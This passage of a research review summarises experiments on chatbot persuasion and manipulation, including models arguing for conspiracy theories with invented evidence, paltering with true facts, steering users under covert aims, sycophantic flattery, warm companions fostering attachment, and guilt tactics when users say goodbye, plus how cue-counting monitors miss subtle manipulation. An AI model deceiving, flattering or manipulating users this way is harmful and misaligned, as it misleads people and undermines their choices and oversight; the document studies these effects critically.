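False beliefs from a chatbot can therefore be corrected under ideal conditions. In the experiments, the correction came within minutes, addressed the exact claims the person had heard, and followed a warning that the earlier conversation was deceptive. Someone misled by a chatbot at home gets no such warning and has no particular reason to look for a correction. The experiments also don't show how well a correction would work a month later.

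In the third experiment, the researchers tried to prevent the harm by telling GPT-4o to persuade people as before but to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its arguments against conspiracy theories remained about as effective, lowering belief by 11.0 points, but its arguments for them now raised belief by only 4.6 points. The share of false claims in its arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8 to 5.9 per cent.

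Part of the improvement came from conversations in which the model stopped following its instruction to argue for the theory. This happened about 15 per cent of the time, and in many of these conversations the model began to present accurate facts and argued against the theory. Belief in the theory fell by 14.4 points in those conversations. When the model did argue for the theory, it still had 64 per cent of the effect it had without the accuracy instruction.

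Much of what remained was probably paltering, which means misleading someone with true statements, such as those about the real plane crashes in the earlier example. A fact-checker who checked each statement separately would find them all true. Paltering also seems to work without an instruction to be accurate. In the first two experiments, the most accurate conversations in favour of a conspiracy theory still raised belief by about 11 points.

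An instruction to be accurate protects users only if the person writing the model's instructions includes it, and a propagandist would not. The fourth experiment therefore tested whether newer models would refuse to mislead. The researchers told four of them to argue for the theory and allowed them to invent evidence.

| Model | Conversations in which it argued for the theory | False share of its claims | Change in belief, in points |
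|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 openly refused in 15.6 per cent of conversations and argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent, so people who talked to it came to believe the theory less. A developer can evidently build a capable model that resists this kind of misuse, but the other three companies had not. Among their models, those that made more false claims were not more persuasive. Claude's claims were false less than half as often as Gemini's, yet it changed people's beliefs at least as much. The models differ in many other ways, so this comparison can't show how much the false claims contributed to persuasion.

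### Lies that people can catch

The participants had nothing to lose by being fooled about a conspiracy theory. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in a quiz of ten two-choice questions. Some took the quiz alone. Others chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who earned money for persuading them. For each question, the researchers randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer.

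People who took the quiz alone got 70.2 per cent of the answers right. With Claude arguing for the right answer they got 82.4 per cent, and with Claude arguing for the wrong one they got 55.1 per cent. The figures for paid human persuaders were 78.0 and 62.4 per cent, so Claude was better at both helping and misleading people.

Deception lowered quiz takers' accuracy by 15.1 percentage points and honest persuasion raised it by 12.2, but there were also more right answers to spoil than wrong ones to correct. Honest persuasion corrected about 41 per cent of the answers that would otherwise have been wrong (12.2 of 29.8 points), while deception spoiled about 22 per cent of those that would have been right (15.1 of 70.2). By this measure honest persuasion was clearly more effective, presumably because many quiz takers already knew the answer. A follow-up with another model, DeepSeek v3, found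 similar rates of 34 and 23 per cent.

Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers also fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question in the quiz, while its success with right answers did not clearly change. Liu and colleagues found that after Claude argued for a wrong answer and the quiz taker remained at least 80 per cent sure of the right one, the quiz taker followed Claude's later advice 60.5 per cent of the time, compared with 72.6 per cent otherwise. They found no such drop for human persuaders.

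People can learn from a lie only if they notice it. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) used questions on subjects such as physics and probability, which students answered about as accurately as if they had guessed. In the first experiment, 123 students discussed five questions with GPT-4.5. Depending on the student's group, the assistant argued for the right answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, it argued against the student's own answer to a question the student had been unsure about. After each conversation, the students learned the correct answer.

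In the last conversation, the assistant with a perfect record persuaded 95 per cent of students. The one that had been wrong four times in a row still persuaded 61 per cent, although about 40 per cent would be expected to switch by chance on a question they were so unsure about.

People who were not shown the correct answers could not tell the helpful assistants from the wrong ones. Jones and colleagues report that people who were shown the answers relied on consistently helpful assistants 67 per cent of the time and on consistently wrong ones 21 per cent. People who were not shown them relied on the helpful assistants 38 per cent of the time and on the wrong ones 48 per cent. These rates are lower than in the first experiment, probably because the later experiments ended with a question the participant had felt sure about.

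The four experiments also showed that the truth had an advantage only when participants were already very confident of their answer. This could explain why honest persuaders had an advantage in the quiz but none on average in the conspiracy experiments, which deliberately selected people who were unsure. People often ask a chatbot about things they don't know, and many of its answers are never clearly tested. Dana, for example, may never find out whether the chatbot was right about how the charge would affect her street.

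Even people who realise that an assistant is unreliable may not work out why. On a seven-point scale, students whose assistant was always wrong rated the idea that it had made honest errors (5.7) almost the same as the idea that someone had told it to mislead them (5.9).

### Hidden aims in everyday advice

Advice can serve someone else's interests without containing a lie. In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave 233 people either three purchases to consider, such as a fitness tracker, or three emotional problems, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. The harmful options included a product that looked cheap but came with a subscription that would eventually exceed the buyer's budget, and responding to an emotional problem by blaming oneself. Participants rated the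 options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with GPT-4o.

A neutral version of the model had instructions to help the user. A second version had a secret aim of steering the user towards a particular harmful option, and a third had the same aim plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

| Version of the model | Switched to a harmful purchase | Switched to a harmful response to an emotional problem |
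|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 28.3% | 12.8% |
| Secret aim | 61.4% | 42.3% |
| Secret aim and list of tactics | 59.6% | 41.5% |

The paper's abstract gives slightly different purchase figures, 35.8 per cent for the neutral version and 62.3 per cent for the version with a secret aim, but the gap is still wide.

Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden aim is enough to cause harm, without sophisticated tactics. This goes a little too far, because the model that wasn't given a list of tactics was still instructed to consider the vulnerabilities in each participant's personality before replying. The experiment shows that adding a list of tactics to those instructions made little difference.

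When the model had the list, it mostly chose pleasant tactics. In the emotional scenarios, 45.8 per cent of its replies tried to make the user feel good and 5.1 per cent used guilt. It made up information in 3.9 per cent of replies about purchases and 1.9 per cent of replies about emotional problems.

Most participants did not seem to realise what the model was doing. Among those making purchases, 86.8 per cent found the version with only a secret aim helpful, compared with 97.5 per cent for the neutral one. Without being asked, 13.2 per cent of those who used the secret-aim version mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9 per cent of those whose model also had the list of tactics. The list therefore made the manipulation easier to notice but no more effective. In the emotional scenarios, fewer than 10 per cent mentioned a hidden motive with either version.

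Each of the six groups had only about 39 people, who chose among products with no brand names for an imaginary user. Someone spending her own money could look up reviews or ask a friend. The experiment is good evidence that a hidden aim can change what people say they would choose, but weaker evidence of how often it would change what they do.

### Google's nine studies

Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on a much larger scale and gave participants what looked like real decisions. Their nine studies covered public policy, finance and health, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies expand on the manipulation results in the Gemini 3 Pro model card, Google's description of the model and its safety tests.

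Participants first gave their view on a policy, two food supplements, or how to divide an investment between two funds. They then either discussed the topic with the model for at least five exchanges or turned over cards with short written arguments. Like the model, the cards favoured one side, so the comparison shows how the effect of a conversation differs from that of reading one-sided material.

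In every conversation, the model had a covert goal, such as winning support for the policy. For half of these participants, its instructions also required particular manipulative tactics. For the rest, the instructions didn't mention tactics and prohibited inventing information or deceiving anyone.

Afterwards, participants could make a commitment in principle, such as signing a petition or asking to see an adviser. They could also donate money from their bonus, invest it or spend it on a supplement trial. The organisations, funds and supplements were fictitious, as participants learned at the end.

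The table gives odds ratios for the conversations compared with the cards. The first number in each cell is for the model instructed to use manipulative tactics, and the second is for the model with only the covert goal.

| Outcome | Public policy | Finance | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held the same view more strongly | 1.46 / 1.39 | 4.76 / 3.53 | 1.04 / 0.73 |
| Changed sides | 2.10 / 1.83 | 3.44 / 3.05 | 1.42 / 0.79 |
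| Made a commitment in principle | 1.34 / 1.25 | 1.20 / 1.16 | 1.07 / 1.05 |
| Committed money | 1.25 / 1.25 | 1.52 / 1.38 | 1.16 / 1.02 |

In public policy, 46 per cent of people who started on the other side changed sides after talking to the model that had only a covert goal, compared with 31 per cent of those who read the cards (odds ratio 1.83). Effects on behaviour were generally smaller than effects on belief. Neither model clearly increased donations, for example, but both led more people to invest their bonus.

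In health, the model given only a covert goal was less likely than the cards to strengthen people's views. Participants found it repetitive and not very knowledgeable about the supplements. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini's safeguards on health topics may have kept it close to the information in its instructions. They also suggest that the cards, which were written as reviews by other users, may have been unusually persuasive.

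The weakness of the cards also explains much of the odds ratio of 4.76 in finance, the largest of the three. The cards strengthened the views of only 17 per cent of people there, against 47 per cent in public policy and 58 per cent in health. After conversations with the model instructed to manipulate, the shares were 49, 56 and 59 per cent, so finance still had the smallest share.

Participants in India differed from those in the UK and the US on most outcomes. For example, they made commitments about policy and health more often, but fewer of them strengthened their views. The comparison combined the different conditions, so it doesn't show whether Indian participants responded more to the AI or were more willing to commit in general.

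### Why counting tactics is not enough

Akbulut and colleagues distinguish how often a model uses manipulative tactics (its propensity) from how much people change (its efficacy). To measure propensity, they had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight manipulative cues, including appeals to guilt, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perception.

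The model used at least one manipulative cue in 30.3 per cent of replies when instructed to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when given only a covert goal, so it sometimes used these tactics without being told to. Appeals to fear were among the most common.

In the policy conversations, instructing the model to manipulate made manipulative cues more than three times as frequent but had little effect on the outcomes. The share of people who changed sides rose from 46 to about 49 per cent, and none of the four policy outcomes differed significantly between the two kinds of instruction. In finance and health, the model instructed to manipulate did better on some measures of belief. The researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations, so they can't tell from those counts whether the tactics caused the differences in finance and health.

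People were less likely to move towards the model's position when it appealed to fear or guilt. Attacks on an outside group and efforts to sow doubt about other sources were associated with more change. This doesn't prove that fear backfires, because the model may have appealed to fear when a participant was already resisting.

Developers can test a model by counting cues in its transcripts, which is easy and puts no volunteers at risk. But training the cues out of a model might leave it almost as persuasive. In the policy studies, the model that used far fewer cues was about as persuasive as the one that used more.

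The eight cues also leave out the charm and reassurance that the model in Sabour and colleagues' experiment tended to use, and the selective use of true facts. Suppose a chatbot warmly and accurately recommends a parking app to Dana because the app's maker has secretly paid for the recommendation. The transcript might contain no suspicious phrases. To recognise the problem, a tester would need to see the chatbot's instructions and know which better options the chatbot left out.

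The model that judged replies for manipulative cues was about 95 per cent accurate on clear examples but only 57 per cent accurate on a set chosen to include difficult ones, where people also disagree about what counts as manipulation. When the researchers replaced the human participants with simulated ones, the share of replies with cues roughly doubled, to 64.5 per cent when the model was instructed to manipulate and 22.3 per cent when it was not. A test on simulated users could therefore misrepresent how a model treats real people.

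### Google's threshold for manipulation

In September 2025, Google added a threshold for harmful manipulation to its *Frontier Safety Framework*, the rules it uses to try to identify and reduce severe risks from its models (Google DeepMind, 2025). The framework lists harmful manipulation under misuse, alongside cyberattacks and dangerous weapons. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) counts manipulation among four areas in which future models may be most likely to pose a severe risk.

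Google DeepMind (2026) calls the threshold exploratory. It covers models that someone could misuse to systematically change people's beliefs and behaviour through direct interactions, in ways that could lead to severe harm. A model that shifted thousands of people's opinions about a road charge would meet this description only if severe harm could follow.

That last condition is hard to test because researchers can't ethically cause severe harm in an experiment. The nine studies instead measured small decisions about petitions and bonuses. Someone at Google then has to judge how much a higher rate of petition signing indicates about the risk of, say, a campaign to turn people against a vaccine. The commentary *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, which covers the version published in April 2026, objects that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement, with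 limited accountability to outsiders.

Outside researchers can also test a model under harsher conditions than the company does. In Google's studies, the model that had no instructions to manipulate was also told not to invent information. Costello and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro permission to invent evidence, and nearly nine in ten of its claims supporting conspiracy theories were false.

The threshold's wording may not cover some kinds of manipulation. It concerns misuse, so it doesn't clearly apply to a model that learns from users' ratings to manipulate them without anyone intending it, as in Williams and colleagues' simulations. It also concerns direct interactions between people and AI, so it would probably not cover a ranking system that showed the same frightening video to millions of people.

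## Flattery, warmth and emotional attachment

A feed affects Dana's feelings through what other people post. The shopkeeper's video can make her angry and a friend's good news can cheer her up, much as in Facebook's emotional contagion experiment. Unlike those posts, a chatbot can respond to what happens in her own life. If she describes a quarrel with her brother over the bakery, it can tell her she was right, sympathise, and ask the next day how things are. People who follow a performer online can also become attached to that performer, who rarely answers them, but hardly anyone grows fond of the software that ranks the posts.

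In most experiments on this kind of influence, researchers changed how a chatbot behaved towards people, then measured how those people felt about themselves, the chatbot and the other people in their lives. They did not give the chatbot a position to argue for.

### What the user experiences

When a chatbot agrees with Dana about her quarrel with her brother, she enjoys hearing that she behaved reasonably. She may become surer that she did, and trust the chatbot more because its judgement matches her own. A chatbot could also be warm without agreeing, for example by telling her kindly that she owes him an apology. A warm tone, humour and expressions of concern may lift her mood and make her feel that she is confiding in someone who cares.

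If a chatbot remembers what a user has told it, she doesn't have to explain her family history again. People tend to remember such things when they are interested, so she may take the chatbot's memory as a sign of interest too. A stable persona, with the same name and sense of humour every day, lets her know what to expect and makes it easier to think of the chatbot as somebody. Losing that persona can hurt. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) notes that users of Replika, an AI companion app, described something like grief when the company removed its erotic role-play.

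Voice adds tone and timing to a chatbot's replies, and Dana can talk to it while she kneads dough, so it may feel more like company. It is also available at four in the morning, when she wouldn't call a friend. Talking to it then could quickly relieve a bad mood, but it also removes one reason to call the friend later.

Researchers have randomly varied chatbots' agreement, warmth, memory and voice. The effects of a persona and of constant availability are harder to isolate, because nearly every chatbot has both.

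### Agreement and the sense of being right

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often chatbots take the user's side. Across requests for advice and descriptions of harmful acts, 11 models endorsed what the user had done or planned 49 per cent more often than people did. They also tested the models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a dispute. Readers had judged every poster to be in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of cases.

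Three experiments with 2,405 Americans then tested the effect of such replies. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read one reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict of their own over eight turns with a model that did one or the other. In an example reproduced by The Decoder, the agreeable model supports a user's decision not to invite a sister and praises how the user communicated.

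Participants rated how right they thought they were and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising. The table shows how much the agreeable replies changed these ratings, in points on a seven-point scale.

| Experiment | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, varying the reply's tone | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined dispute, varying the stated source | +1.53 | −1.03 |
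| Real conflict, live conversation | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Participants also wrote to the other person in the dispute. About 75 per cent apologised or admitted fault after critical replies, compared with 50 per cent after agreeable ones. Participants still rated the agreeable replies 9 to 15 per cent higher for quality and were more willing to return for similar advice. In the live conversations, they trusted the agreeable model more to be competent and honest.

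Warmth did not explain these results. In the first experiment, a friendly, human-like tone did not affect how people judged the dispute. In the second, Cheng and colleagues told some participants that a person had written the reply and others that an AI had. People thought less of the advice when they believed it came from an AI, but it influenced them just as much. Labelling a reply as AI-written would therefore offer little protection against flattery.

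The comparison was between agreement and criticism, so some of the difference must come from people who became less sure of themselves after hearing that they had behaved badly. Cheng and colleagues did not include a neutral reply, partly because people tended to read neutral replies as mild approval. In the live experiment, nobody had established who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some of the people whom the model reassured may have deserved the reassurance.

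### Three weeks of agreement

Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) did use a neutral model in a later set of experiments, reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They instructed one version of GPT-4o to support the user's views. For the neutral version, they had the model write a reply and then removed any approval in a second step.

In one experiment, 592 people described a personal problem, discussed it with one of the two versions, and then imagined discussing it with a friend, partner or relative. Those who used the agreeable version expected to need slightly more effort to make that person understand them (0.18 SD). They also felt more strongly that they had already talked about the problem enough (0.26 SD).

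In the main trial, which lasted three weeks, researchers randomly assigned 1,364 people to an agreeable model, a neutral one, one that challenged their views, or no chatbot. Those with a chatbot had twelve conversations about personal matters. People with the agreeable model became less satisfied with their real social interactions than people with the neutral one, averaging 5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale. They did not spend less time with others. Most people still preferred to take personal problems to friends and family, but the agreeable model narrowed that preference by 0.37 points.

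Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that participants had begun to compare the chatbot with other people. With the neutral model, participants felt that people understood them better than the chatbot did, by 0.56 points. With the agreeable model, the gap was only 0.13 points, and a smaller gap was associated with lower social satisfaction. This association is a correlation, because the researchers randomised the model's behaviour, not how understood participants felt.

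The difference in satisfaction is small, about a fifth of a point. The conversation topics also gave unusual opportunity for flattery, since many involved questionable choices, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The group with no chatbot did not take the weekly surveys, so it is unclear whether the agreeable model lowered satisfaction or the neutral one raised it.

Compared with the neutral model, agreement also affected people's judgement less than Cheng and colleagues' results might suggest. It did not make participants less willing to accept that they could be wrong. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, one agreeable conversation about a conflict did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. Much of the effect in Cheng and colleagues' experiments may therefore have come from the criticism the other group received. Flattery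 can still do harm, because a person who has behaved badly may need criticism that an agreeable chatbot might not give.

Finally, 500 people tried all three styles without labels and chose one to continue with. Of these, 54.6 per cent chose the agreeable model. They often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. Many users would choose a flattering chatbot if they could pick its personality, as some companies now allow.

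### An agreeable manner and a fixed position

A chatbot can flatter someone while arguing against her. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, studied this in spoken conversations of about ten minutes with GPT-4o. Before and after the conversation, their 616 British participants placed their views on feminism on a scale from 0 (it has not gone far enough) to 10 (it has gone too far). The researchers instructed the model to hold either position or neither, and never told it to persuade. A control group recorded their views without talking to a model.

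Compared with that group, the model moved people 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when assigned that position and 0.38 points towards "too far" when assigned the other. With no assigned position, it still moved them 0.37 points towards "not far enough".

A different language model then classified each of the 452 transcripts as sycophantic or not. Sycophancy included softening a disagreement so much that the user's opinion went unchallenged. The model classified 98 per cent of the conversations without an assigned position as sycophantic, and about 87 per cent of those with one. People in sycophantic conversations felt better, thought the AI shared more of their views and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not change more than other participants' did.

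The researchers randomly assigned the model's position but not its agreeableness, so these are correlations. Only about 40 conversations lacked sycophancy, too few to rule out an effect of about half a point in either direction, which is larger than the effect the model had when it argued that feminism had gone too far. The study is therefore weak evidence that flattery doesn't change opinions. It is better evidence that a model can change people's minds while remaining agreeable, and that how persuasive people find a case is a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

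The results are also easier to reconcile with those of Cheng and colleagues than they first appear. When Dana asks about her quarrel, telling her that she was right both flatters her and answers her question. But on a political question, the model can praise her remark as thoughtful and still present evidence for the other side.

### Models tuned to seek a relationship

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tested the effects of warmth using five versions of Llama-3.1-70B, an open model from Meta, ranging from cold and formal to very warm. They made these versions with a steering vector, a fixed set of numbers that researchers add to a model's internal calculations to strengthen a trait, or subtract to weaken it. The warm versions joked, claimed to have feelings and experiences, and showed a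 personal interest in the user.

The trial randomly assigned each of 2,028 British adults to one version, and they had a short conversation with it every weekday for four weeks. It also randomised whether people discussed personal matters or politics, and whether the model could access their earlier conversations.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people found the warm versions 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first conversation, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. Signs of attachment did not fade in the same way. People with a warm version reported 6.0 points more sadness when conversations ended and a 5.8-point stronger intention to seek AI companionship in future. Kirk and colleagues compare this to dependence on drugs or gambling, in which people can keep wanting something they enjoy less and less.

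A moderately warm version was more appealing than the warmest one and produced the most attachment. The researchers also tested 100 commercial and open models and found that models had become warmer between 2023 and 2025. The typical 2025 model was a little over halfway in warmth from the unaltered Llama to the version with the strongest effects.

The comparison with dependence needs some caution. Sadness rose mainly in the final week, when participants knew they were about to lose access, and people are often a little sad when something pleasant ends. The researchers also found that 23 per cent of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, but ratings go up and down for many reasons, so some people would fit this description by chance. In the randomised comparison, which is more informative, about one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version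 instead of a cold one.

To test behaviour, the researchers let participants spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot at the end, and 44 per cent did. Their odds were about twice those of people in a companion study who had talked to a chatbot only once, a month earlier. The researchers did not randomly assign people between the two studies, so differences between the participants could have contributed to the gap.

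Talking to warm versions of the AI for a month did not improve people's mental health or make them less lonely. The estimated effect on a combined measure of depression, anxiety and well-being was zero, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from −0.05 to 0.05 SD. For loneliness and social connection it was 0.04 SD, with an interval from −0.02 to 0.10. These intervals rule out all but small average effects, good or bad, though a few people could still have changed a lot. Warm versions improved people's mood right after a conversation by 2.5 points, but this effect shrank over the month. People who discussed personal matters ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed politics, by 0.06 SD.

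Memory hardly affected how much participants liked the model, although they noticed when it remembered them. They rated its memory 84 out of 100, compared with 33 for the version without access to earlier conversations. Warmth may have created some of the same impression, because people thought the warm versions were more personalised even when those versions remembered nothing. In Ibrahim and colleagues' trial, people also felt increasingly understood by a chatbot that started each conversation afresh. Memory could have stronger effects in a commercial product that holds years of someone's disclosures than it did over four weeks of short conversations.

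The warm versions also changed what people believed about AI. Participants became 14.5 points more inclined to see the chatbot as a friend than a tool, and 4.9 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious. A single conversation had no detectable effect on that second belief. Kirk and colleagues' result shows that a chatbot's manner can change a belief even when nobody intends it to.

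### Relief of loneliness and heavy use

People who feel alone have good reason to talk to a chatbot. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), participants talked to an artificial companion every day for a week and felt less lonely after each conversation than before it. On most days they were also less lonely than a control group. They underestimated how much the conversations would help. Loneliness also fell over the week in the control group, so the conversations did not cause the whole decline.

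*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest trial of ChatGPT and loneliness. Researchers from MIT and OpenAI asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice. They also randomly assigned each person to discuss anything they liked, a daily personal question or a daily impersonal question.

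On average, participants ended the month slightly less lonely but also socialised slightly less. Everyone in the trial used a chatbot, so either change could be due to something else, such as the season.

The random assignments had small effects. For the same amount of use, people assigned to either voice ended 0.03 to 0.04 points less lonely than people assigned to text, on a scale from 1 to 4. That is about 0.05 of the standard deviation in loneliness at the start. They were also less emotionally dependent on the chatbot, by 0.07 to 0.11 points on a five-point scale. People assigned personal questions ended 0.03 points lonelier than people who could choose any subject, but slightly less dependent.

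Even these comparisons are not purely random, because the researchers adjusted for how long people talked, and that depended partly on whether they were assigned voice or text. People with the expressive voice averaged 6.2 minutes a day, compared with 4.4 for text. Still, the results do not support the expectation that a more human-sounding chatbot makes people more dependent. Fang and colleagues suggest that text may let people imagine whatever personality suits them. People also disclosed more about themselves in text, possibly because typing is more private.

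Participants who talked to the chatbot longest ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers accounted for differences at the start. But the researchers did not assign how long participants talked, so this finding does not show whether heavy use caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might become lonelier and turn to the chatbot more as a result. Long conversations might also make people lonelier by taking up time they would otherwise spend with friends. To separate these explanations, researchers would have to assign some people to ten minutes a day and others to an hour.

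The benefit over a week and the lack of one over a month are compatible, because a conversation can relieve loneliness for an evening without changing how many friends a person has. These studies recruited broadly from the general public, so they provide little evidence about people who are housebound or have nobody else to talk to. Those people could benefit more from a chatbot and also come to depend on it more.

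### When the user says goodbye

Companies that run companion apps earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising, so they have a commercial reason to keep people talking. De Freitas and colleagues noticed that many users say goodbye to a chatbot before they leave, as they would to a person, which lets the app detect that they are about to go.

The researchers had GPT-4o play the user on six popular companion apps and say goodbye after four exchanges of small talk. In 37 per cent of 1,200 farewells, the companion's reply used one of six tactics to delay the user. Some replies made the user feel guilty for leaving so soon, and some hinted at something interesting the companion had yet to tell. In others, the companion role-played physically holding the user back.

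Experiments with 3,300 American adults tested similar replies in controlled conversations. The most effective tactic raised activity after saying goodbye, such as the number of messages sent, to as much as 14 times that of the comparison group. People normally do very little after saying goodbye, so even a short exchange can multiply the figure. Participants stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment, and some of the extra messages may have been complaints.

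The tactics could drive users away from a company's app in the long run. In the last experiment, people who received such replies were more likely to call the app manipulative and to say they would stop using it, particularly when the companion sounded needy or controlling. These were stated intentions, and the researchers did not track whether users of a real app left.

An appeal to guilt at this moment is clearly manipulation by the earlier definition, even if it delays someone by only a minute. Whether anyone intended it is unclear. A company might have written the tactic into the app's instructions, training for engagement might have rewarded it, or the model might have learned it from clingy characters in fiction. A feed can start another video automatically, but it can't reply when someone says she is going to bed.

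Gentler manipulation may be harder to resist because people don't see it as manipulation. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 people pairs of chatbot replies, one manipulative and one neutral, in eleven situations. Participants noticed intrusive questions and false claims to authority, but often took flattery and politeness for ordinary chatbot behaviour. Some recognised that a reply was manipulative but preferred it because it was comforting. The study is too small to show how common these reactions are, but Sabour and colleagues' experiment also found that pleasant tactics aroused little suspicion.

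### Delusions linked to chatbot use

A delusion is a false belief held with complete conviction despite clear evidence against it. *Playing with the dials of belief*, by Morrin and colleagues (2026), reports that clinicians have begun to describe patients whose delusions seem closely connected to long conversations with a language model. In some cases the conversations appear linked to when the delusion began, and in others to what it was about. Many more users report milder changes that don't amount to an illness, such as stronger convictions or a sense of revelation.

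So far the clinical evidence is mainly descriptions of individual cases. A case can show that someone's delusion took its content from a chatbot, but not that the person would have stayed well without one. Some people develop psychosis, a loss of contact with reality that often includes delusions, whether or not they use AI. Suppose 2 people in 10,000 do so each year for reasons unrelated to AI. Among 100 million chatbot users, that would be 20,000 people a year, and many of them would have talked to a chatbot about their fears beforehand. These figures are invented, but they illustrate why even a large number of cases would not establish that chatbots cause psychosis.

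Prior vulnerability is the main competing explanation. A person may already have a history of psychosis, or be isolated, short of sleep or taking drugs. The early stages of an illness can also keep someone awake and preoccupied, and he may spend whole nights with a chatbot as a result. On this view, the illness would have appeared anyway, and the technology supplies its theme. Psychiatrists described delusions about radio and television long before chatbots existed.

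Vulnerability and the chatbot's behaviour could both matter, however. Unlike a radio, a chatbot can tell a frightened person that he is right to be suspicious. Morrin and colleagues focus on behaviours that developers can adjust, the "dials" of their title, and argue that these could affect how people form and revise beliefs. Several of the features described earlier might combine. If a man suspects that his neighbours are spying on him, an agreeable chatbot may accept each new piece of evidence. Memory could bring the suspicion into conversations about other things, and constant availability would let him pursue it late at night, when a friend would have told him to sleep.

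Experiments on ordinary users weakly support parts of this account. People who heard agreement were more certain of being right than people who heard criticism. Over three weeks, Ibrahim and colleagues' agreeable model left people more certain than the model that challenged them did, but no more certain than the neutral model did. If the same holds for someone who is becoming ill, having no one to contradict him may do more damage than the praise. None of these experiments studied delusions, and becoming slightly more confident about a family quarrel may have little in common with psychosis.

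Researchers can't ethically try to induce a delusion, but they could compare people who used more agreeable models with people with similar medical histories who used less agreeable ones. They could also use dated conversation logs to check whether the first symptoms came before heavy use. Developers can act before such studies exist, because agreeing with a man who believes his neighbours are spying on him is bad for him whether his illness began before or after he started using the chatbot.

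## How far influence reaches outside experiments

In most of the chatbot experiments described so far, researchers recruited people and had them talk to a model about a set subject. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) calls this "enforced exposure". Outside an experiment, Dana may never discuss the road charge with a chatbot. If she does, she can stop after one reply, and over the following weeks she will also hear from her customers, her brother and campaigners on both sides.

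### From a conversation to a population

To estimate the effect on a whole city, the effect per conversation has to be scaled down:

average shift = share who meet the argument × share of those who attend to it × effect on those who attend

Suppose a campaign for the charge texts every adult in the city an invitation to chat with its AI. If 60 per cent read the text, 5 per cent of those readers have a conversation, and the conversation moves them 10 points on average on a 100-point scale, the average shift across the city is 0.6 × 0.05 × 10 = 0.3 points. If the opposing campaign does the same with equal skill, the two shifts roughly cancel.

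Feeds and chatbots differ mainly in how many people they reach and how much attention those people pay. A feed shows political posts to many people who didn't ask for them, but they scroll past most posts quickly. A chatbot usually responds only when asked, so fewer people see its arguments, but those who do are likely to read them.

Between 8 and 40 per cent of US adults have used AI for election information, depending on the survey and its wording, according to *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), a post on the blog of Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. These figures may leave out AI summaries in search engines, which 65 per cent of Americans report seeing at least sometimes. Many of the people who used AI for election information presumably wanted a fact, such as a candidate's position on abortion, rather than a debate about their vote.

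### Eight weeks with a covert chatbot

Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested the effect of a chatbot that tries to persuade people only when the subject comes up naturally in conversation. He randomly assigned 3,160 people to one of three groups. One group used a custom-built chatbot for eight weeks. Whenever a particular economic policy came up, the chatbot argued against the view the person had held at the start, without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Another group used an unmodified chatbot. The third used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

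Eight weeks of covert argument shifted attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation shifted them by 0.36. Kalla equates these effects with shifts of 1 and 21 percentage points, respectively, on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

We can roughly estimate the uncertainty in the smaller figure from the sample size. If the groups were equal, each had about 1,050 people, and a simple comparison between two of them would have a margin of error of about 0.085 SD. Adjusting for people's initial opinions could reduce this to about 0.06 SD if the correlation between opinions before and after was 0.7. The 95 per cent confidence interval would then run from about −0.03 to 0.09 SD. The true effect could be zero or nearly three times the estimate, but even the top of that range is about a quarter of the open conversation's effect.

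The result also depends on how often the policy came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and work emails could easily go eight weeks without mentioning the policy. If the covert argument was as effective as the open one on everyone who encountered it, an average effect of 0.034 SD would mean that only about 9 per cent of participants did. If half of them encountered it, the effect on each was about 0.07 SD, a fifth of the open conversation's effect.

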